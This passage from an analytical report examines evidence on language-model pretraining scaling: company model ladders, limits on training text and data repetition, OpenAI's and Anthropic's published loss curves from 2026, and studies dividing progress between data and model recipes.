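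Larger companies seem to face the same choice. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in model capabilities and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. On this view, a laboratory with spare compute has better uses for it than repeating a known recipe at a larger size.

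### The ladders that companies build

Companies train matched series of models, mainly to decide which recipe changes to keep. Reflection tested every proposed change to Beam's recipe on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before training the full model. All the models in a test had the same number of tokens per active parameter and the same ratio of width to depth.

*Beam Model Technical Report* fits the losses of the old recipe with a power law in compute plus a constant floor. It uses this fit to calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the loss of a run with a changed recipe. Dividing this by the compute the run actually used gives the compute efficiency of the change. A value of 1.2 means the old recipe would have needed 20% more compute.

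Reflection disregards differences of less than 5%, which could come from random variation. By the Hoffmann exponents, 5% more compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 0.7%, so the runs have to match very closely for the method to work. The company also found little useful signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Many models in the public suites are smaller, including the three smallest Pythia models. They may still help establish the shape of a curve, but Reflection's experience suggests they are poor guides to which recipe will do better at scale.

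Beam's final loss matched Reflection's prediction, and the report describes the recipe as scaling predictably over four orders of magnitude in compute. This is useful evidence from above 10^24 FLOP, though the last increase in compute was fairly small. If the ladder used Beam's own ratio of about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, the 6-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the final run used only 15 times as much. Unlike Marin, Reflection published its forecast only after the run was over. Its ladder also has the same limitation as Cerebras-GPT, since a single ratio can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text.

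Magic tests each change on three models that span two orders of magnitude in compute. Every few weeks it combines the successful changes in a run at a tenth of full scale, and every few months it does a full-scale run. It has published losses for four models trained with its V5 recipe, in bits per byte:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
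| About 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 1.12 × 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Loss keeps falling on all three kinds of text, but the last step up in compute lowers it much less than the one before. On research papers, the reduction per tenfold increase in compute shrinks from 0.049 to 0.024 bits per byte. The Hoffmann exponents imply that each tenfold increase should bring about 70% of the previous gain, but here it brings only half.

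This could mean that the recipe has a steeper curve and a higher floor. A curve through the three larger runs levels off at about 0.36 bits per byte, which would leave little to gain on this kind of text. Or the largest run may have underperformed, perhaps because of poor settings or repeated data. The smallest run could help decide between these explanations, but Magic does not list its exact compute. It also withholds the parameter and token counts of all four models, so outsiders can't check whether the models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

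Secrecy limits most of this evidence. AI companies have long treated loss curves as sensitive because the curves reveal how good their data, architecture and algorithms are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that these companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish data on it. They may therefore have already done many of the runs needed to study returns above 10^23 FLOP.

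### The supply of text

Even a well-funded open project would have trouble extending a suite to 10^26 FLOP without repeating text. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3D², FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. At about 39 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the same run needs about 25 trillion.

The same formula gives the largest compute-optimal run that a collection of text can support without repetition.

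| Text | Unique tokens | Largest run without repetition (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 334 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| OLMo 2 pretraining mixture | 3.9 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Beam's training data (not public) | 13.7 trillion | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| Needed for 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 10^26 |

The largest Pythia and Cerebras-GPT runs took 2.2 and 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the most their training data, the Pile, could support without repetition. Using ten times as much compute would have meant repeating the Pile about twice over. The Pile has since been removed over copyright, so researchers can't rely on an official copy to add a larger model to either suite.

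Projects can collect more text than the OLMo 2 team did. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used 18 trillion tokens, though that figure counts training tokens rather than unique text. Magic lists higher figures for commercial models, with 20 trillion tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A project can also get more training data by filtering less strictly, but this changes the recipe because filters affect the kind of text a model sees as well as the amount. *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its selected mathematics, science and programming pages, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. If a suite used strict filters for its small models and looser ones for its large models, scale would no longer be the only difference between them.

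#### How repetition breaks the match

Repeating text causes a subtler mismatch. Suppose a team has 3.9 trillion unique tokens. Its runs of up to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP train on no repeated text, but a compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP makes almost five passes over the collection. The small and large models then have different recipes even though they draw on the same data.

The Hoffmann formula gives a rough bound on the penalty for repeating text. If repeated text is as useful as new text, there is no penalty. If the model learns nothing from it, the large run has only 3.9 trillion useful tokens and its loss is 0.043 nats higher. The whole improvement expected from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is 0.047 nats, so a team that had run out of new text could wrongly conclude that returns to scale had nearly vanished. The true penalty should be well below 0.043 nats unless the model starts to memorize. Reflection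 chose to go through its code 2.3 times on average, which suggests that a few passes do little harm.

Reflection solved this problem by making its small runs repeat data as well. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.7 passes. The number of passes varied by subject, from 0.7 for multilingual web pages to 2.1 for science and technical text and 2.3 for code. A small model trained on 1 trillion tokens from the full collection would need about 0.35 trillion of the 3.6 trillion available tokens of code, so it would never see the same file twice.

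To prevent this, Reflection shrinks each source in proportion to the length of the run, a procedure it calls data-limited subsampling. The small model in this example gets about 0.15 trillion tokens of code and also goes through them 2.3 times. A data change that looks good only because the text is fresh should then lose its advantage in the small runs too.

The correction works for one target at a time. A run with ten times Beam's compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 43 trillion unique tokens to keep the same number of passes. If Reflection couldn't find them, it would have to make more passes over the data and retrain the ladder on smaller subsamples so that the small runs still matched. A fixed suite such as Pythia or Delphi can't include this correction for a future frontier run, because nobody knows in advance how much repetition that run will need.

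### What could still change above the suites' range

The suites already make it unlikely that a general slowdown begins below 10^23 FLOP in a well-tuned recipe. If each tenfold increase in compute from 10^22 FLOP onward had removed only 16% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, then by the Hoffmann formula Delphi's largest run would have ended about 0.06 nats above its forecast. That gap would have been visible, because Marin's forecasts typically miss by about 0.02 nats, and this one missed by less. Beam's success also makes an abrupt halt in improvement between 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP unlikely, at least for one mixture-of-experts recipe.

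The same slowdown would be much harder to detect if it began at 10^25 FLOP. Less reducible loss remains at that scale, so by 10^26 FLOP the run's loss would be only about 0.02 nats above the forecast. That gap is no larger than the usual error, so a single run at frontier compute would not be enough to reveal the slowdown.

Models are also unlikely to hit the irreducible loss suddenly, because the fitted curves approach it gradually. At 10^26 FLOP, the Hoffmann formula still leaves 0.11 nats of reducible loss, and the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* leave about 0.06.

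A shortage of fresh text is the most plausible cause of a real break in the scaling trend above the compute range the suites cover. The shortage begins to affect compute-optimal runs at around 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, depending on the text collection, which is just where the open suites end.

Training can also become unstable. Magic recalls that its first attempts to scale up, in late 2024, kept failing in many different ways. Reflection found that the mechanism that sends tokens to experts can become unstable in large models, particularly late in training, so it gradually made its adjustments to that mechanism smaller. Engineers can usually repair such faults, which make large runs more expensive and less predictable but do not show that a stable model of the same size would have performed badly.

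Batch size may become a problem at the frontier even if everything else works. Delphi's largest run took about 75,000 steps, with batches of 8.4 million tokens. At that batch size, a run on 18 trillion tokens would take more than 2 million sequential steps, so developers use larger batches to finish sooner. Beam's warm-up figures imply batches of about 50 million tokens. Nobody has tested Delphi's learning-rate rule at that batch size, and a poorly chosen learning rate there would look like weaker returns to scale.

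Returns could also be better than the suites suggest, because some recipe improvements help large models more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts models need 1.1 times less compute than dense ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times less at 10^25. The growing models that Chen and colleagues tested showed a milder effect of this kind. A team that chooses its recipe using only small runs might reject such an improvement, and its suite would then show lower returns than a laboratory gets by testing it at full scale.

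## What the laboratories' own loss curves add

Two leading laboratories recently published pretraining losses that they had long kept secret. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a curve of the company's losses and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. On December 4, Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, replied with that company's curve. The curves include much stronger models than any open suite does, but these models do not share a recipe.

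### What the companies published

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, the loss had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model by November 2026. GPT-4 therefore gave the right token a probability of about 40% (the geometric mean over all tokens), and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

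Cotra and Denain of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses to get their rates of 0.022 and 0.156 a year. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep. Only a few models come after the bend, so that ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it between 4 and 10, depending on how the trend is fitted. At the earlier rate, the drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken six and a half years.

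Anthropic's Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, which suggests that they share a base model. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. In November the best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, and an internal model had a loss of 0.225.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Between April and November 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year if we count the internal model, but only 0.022 among released models. METR also sees a less clear acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat.

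Measured loss was still falling at both companies in late 2026, so neither had reached a point where better pretraining no longer improves prediction. Outsiders cannot check whether each run did as well as its scaling curve predicted, because they do not have the forecasts.

### Why a curve over time is not a scaling curve

The horizontal axis of both charts is the date, and companies change their recipes as well as their compute from one model to the next. We can write the combined effect as

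L = E + K / (R × C)^γ,

where C is training compute and R is the compute efficiency of the current recipe relative to the first one. Researchers call the product R × C effective compute. A matched suite keeps R fixed and varies C, which reveals γ, the steepness of the returns to scale. A curve over time reflects only the product.

A flat stretch in a laboratory's loss curve is poor evidence that returns to scale have run out. OpenAI's losses were nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which might have suggested that pretraining had stopped yielding gains, but Mowshowitz dates a renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. A steep stretch is also poor evidence of high returns, because a new recipe can lower the loss without extra compute.

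The heights of the two curves aren't comparable either, because each company used its own test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Even within OpenAI's curve, a change of tokenizer may distort the comparison. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it can split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it needs 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 0.05. The curve would then look less flat before 2026, and the acceleration would shrink from about sevenfold to a little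 over fourfold. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids this problem.

#### The missing floor

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes in his own post. One is that nobody knows how low the test loss can go. Without this floor, which is E in the formula, we cannot convert a fall in loss into a multiple of compute.

The table converts falling loss into growth in effective compute for three guesses at the loss floor E, using the Hoffmann exponent of γ = 0.154. The yearly figures come from METR's two slopes. If loss falls by s a year, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(s/(γ(L − E))) a year, with L set to 0.90 before the bend and 0.82 after it.

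| Assumed floor (nats) | Growth in effective compute, GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | Yearly growth before the bend | Yearly growth after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6-fold | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 17-fold | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| 0.6 | 62-fold | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |

If the floor is 0.3, growth in compute would nearly account for the acceleration, since Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If the floor is 0.6, better recipes would have to supply a further factor of 20 a year. We therefore can't tell from the published losses whether the acceleration came mainly from compute or from recipes. The exponent is also a guess, because OpenAI's recipes and test text differ from those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

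All three rows imply that effective compute for pretraining grew slowly before 2026. Frontier compute as a whole was growing much faster, so OpenAI was probably not putting most of that growth into larger pretraining runs.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One explanation for the jump combines a return to larger runs with a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could also use compute that it previously could not.

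The dates roughly allow for a further increase in scale between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. gw infers from OpenAI's chart that the two are five or six months apart, and outside estimates suggest that a very large training run takes three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the fast decline is a one-time catch-up and should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. METR's steeper line would then reflect a step down in loss rather than a lasting change of pace. With less than a year of data, the two look much alike.

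Larsen and colleagues expect a similar pattern if companies agree to cap pretraining loss but continue their research. Unused improvements would accumulate, and a company that later abandoned the cap could catch up very quickly.

OpenAI's next models should help show whether the recent speedup is a catch-up or a lasting change. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. The company would get from its internal model's loss of 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months at METR's recent rate, but would need one and a half to two and a half years at the rate before 2026.

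The pace of recipe improvement may also have increased permanently. Anthropic reached its lowest losses in a year when most of its released models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so compute alone is unlikely to explain its curve. But an industry-wide improvement in research should appear at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's released models show little sign of it. This favours an explanation specific to OpenAI, although a few months of releases cannot rule out a smaller speed-up at both companies.

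#### Whether the test set favours newer models

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The company tested its models on code, and developers have put more emphasis on code when training recent models. Loss on code could therefore fall quickly while loss on other text follows its old trend. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

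Ivanov's finding that code and web text give much the same result counts against the objection. Ivanov used 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and three data sets each of code, web text and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' training data ended.

However, the match was sometimes weaker for individual data sets, and OpenAI's sample comes from a single company's codebase. The study also did not look for a bend in 2026 or include OpenAI's models. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

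Training choices can also change the measured loss. 机器之心 relays Kaplan's warning that a developer can make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test data drift from the format of the training data. Kaplan worries that a cap on loss would encourage such choices, but they can also distort a loss curve unintentionally. A company that stopped lowering the learning rate because it planned to continue training would report a higher loss for an equally promising model.

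### A bend in loss without a bend in capability

A sudden improvement in pretraining should make broad measures of capability rise faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did so in early 2026. The table lists the published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. These scores are only roughly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration.

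| Model | Loss on its developer's test text | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

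METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on December 5, according to Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the long reasoning a model writes before it answers. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by about 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. If OpenAI's gains came first from better use of output tokens and later from pretraining, the index could rise steadily even though loss barely fell at first and then fell sharply.

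The explanation requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. METR presents it as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its reports. Scoring the same models while allowing them hardly any output would test it directly. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should show a bend in 2026. If they don't, the acceleration in loss may be partly an artefact, or may reflect knowledge of code that broad benchmarks hardly test.

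### Using small matched runs to divide the credit

OpenAI could measure how much of the acceleration came from better recipes by training ladders of small models with its old and new recipes and testing both on the same text. The horizontal distance between the two loss curves would give R, the gain from recipes. If effective compute had grown 17-fold and R were 6, the remaining factor of nearly 3 would be due to compute. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know the recipes.

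Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a similar experiment with public recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe (architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings) that represented the techniques known at the time, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2. They also chose a public text collection for each year, then trained models on combinations of recipe and collection at several compute budgets up to 10^19 FLOP. Pairing an old model recipe with new data, or the reverse, separates gains due to the recipe from gains due to the data, which normally arrive together.

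The text collections changed greatly over those six years. OpenWebText, the 2019 choice, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb came from much larger web scrapes, from which trained classifiers selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They did several training runs with different seeds to reduce the noise in these scores. Comparing loss would have been unfair, because a model predicts text best when the text resembles its training data.

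At 10^19 FLOP, data improvements between 2019 and 2025 raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and model improvements raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han express the difference as a ratio of 3.24 in favour of data. Because efficiency gains multiply, a logarithmic scale is a more natural way to compare them. On that scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain and model improvements for about one third.

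The gains from data and from model design hardly depended on each other. A model that added one effect for data and one for design explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold a year that Ord took from Epoch AI.

#### Limits of the experiment

The largest budget is a ten-millionth of frontier compute, and Patel and Han give two reasons the balance could differ at larger scales. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, whereas large models may cope better with a broader, lower-quality mixture. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and frontier developers train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. After heavy filtering, they would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which lowers performance.

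The size of the newer collections has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP without repetition, just above the largest budget in the experiment. The 12-fold gain therefore probably reflects the quality of the newer text much more than its quantity. A run of 10^23 FLOP would need about 580 billion tokens, or more than 60 passes through OpenWebText. At that scale, having more text would be a large part of the newer collections' advantage.

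The experiment may also undervalue model improvements. Patel and Han argue that these improvements helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they prevented unstable training, memory shortages and very slow runs. Small models seldom have these problems, so a technique that prevents a failure like the one Marin had at 32 billion parameters could be essential to a large run but bring almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP.

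The makers of newer corpora select text partly for its effect on model performance. If they measure that effect with benchmarks like those in OLMES, their corpora will raise OLMES scores more than performance on other tasks. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and could not include the laboratories' private collections. Their split between data and model design is therefore good evidence about small open models, but weak evidence about what changed at OpenAI in 2026.

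### Improvements whose value grows with scale

Small suites understate improvements that make the loss curve steeper. Suppose two recipes share the same floor and perform equally well at a compute budget C₀, but the new recipe has exponent γ₂ and the old one γ₁. The old recipe then needs

(C/C₀)^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

times as much compute to match the new one at budget C. If the new exponent is 10% larger and the recipes are equal at 10^19 FLOP, the advantage is 1.26-fold at 10^20, 2.5-fold at 10^23 and fivefold at 10^26. A suite that stopped at 10^20 FLOP would miss most of this advantage.

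Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a large effect of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added less than another factor of ten.

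Gundlach and colleagues then trained two architectures at several scales. They compared the transformer, which current language models use, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. Loss fell faster with compute in the transformer, so its advantage grew with scale. By extrapolating this difference, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

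That total is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating small-scale curves far beyond the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in scaling for many of the other innovations they tested, which is consistent with the parallel curves Hestness and colleagues found. A few exceptional changes may therefore account for most of the scale-dependent gain. The switch to transformers came before 2019, so it cannot explain why the gains Patel and Han measured were modest.

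### How much a fixed-recipe slope can describe

If most new recipes shift the loss curve without changing its slope, a slope measured in a matched suite remains useful after the suite's recipe is out of date. Once a few small runs have located the new curve, a laboratory can use the slope to estimate how much further compute would lower loss under the new recipe. It can also use the slope to convert a fall in loss into an equivalent amount of compute, as Reflection does when deciding whether to keep a change.

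The slope alone cannot predict how an industry's loss will fall over several years, because the loss also depends on how fast recipes improve. If compute grows fivefold a year and recipes improve 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's experiment, recipes supply about 28% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. With Ord's figures of fourfold and threefold, they supply 44%. By Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, the share would be more than half. A forecast that holds the recipe fixed would therefore leave out between a quarter and more than half of the progress.

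The omission does not always make the forecast too pessimistic. Patel and Han note that data improvements could slow if developers run short of new text and synthetic text proves a poor substitute, since better selection can improve a fixed collection only so much. They also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements by experiment, which might speed up progress. A matched suite cannot predict either change, because it holds the data recipe fixed.
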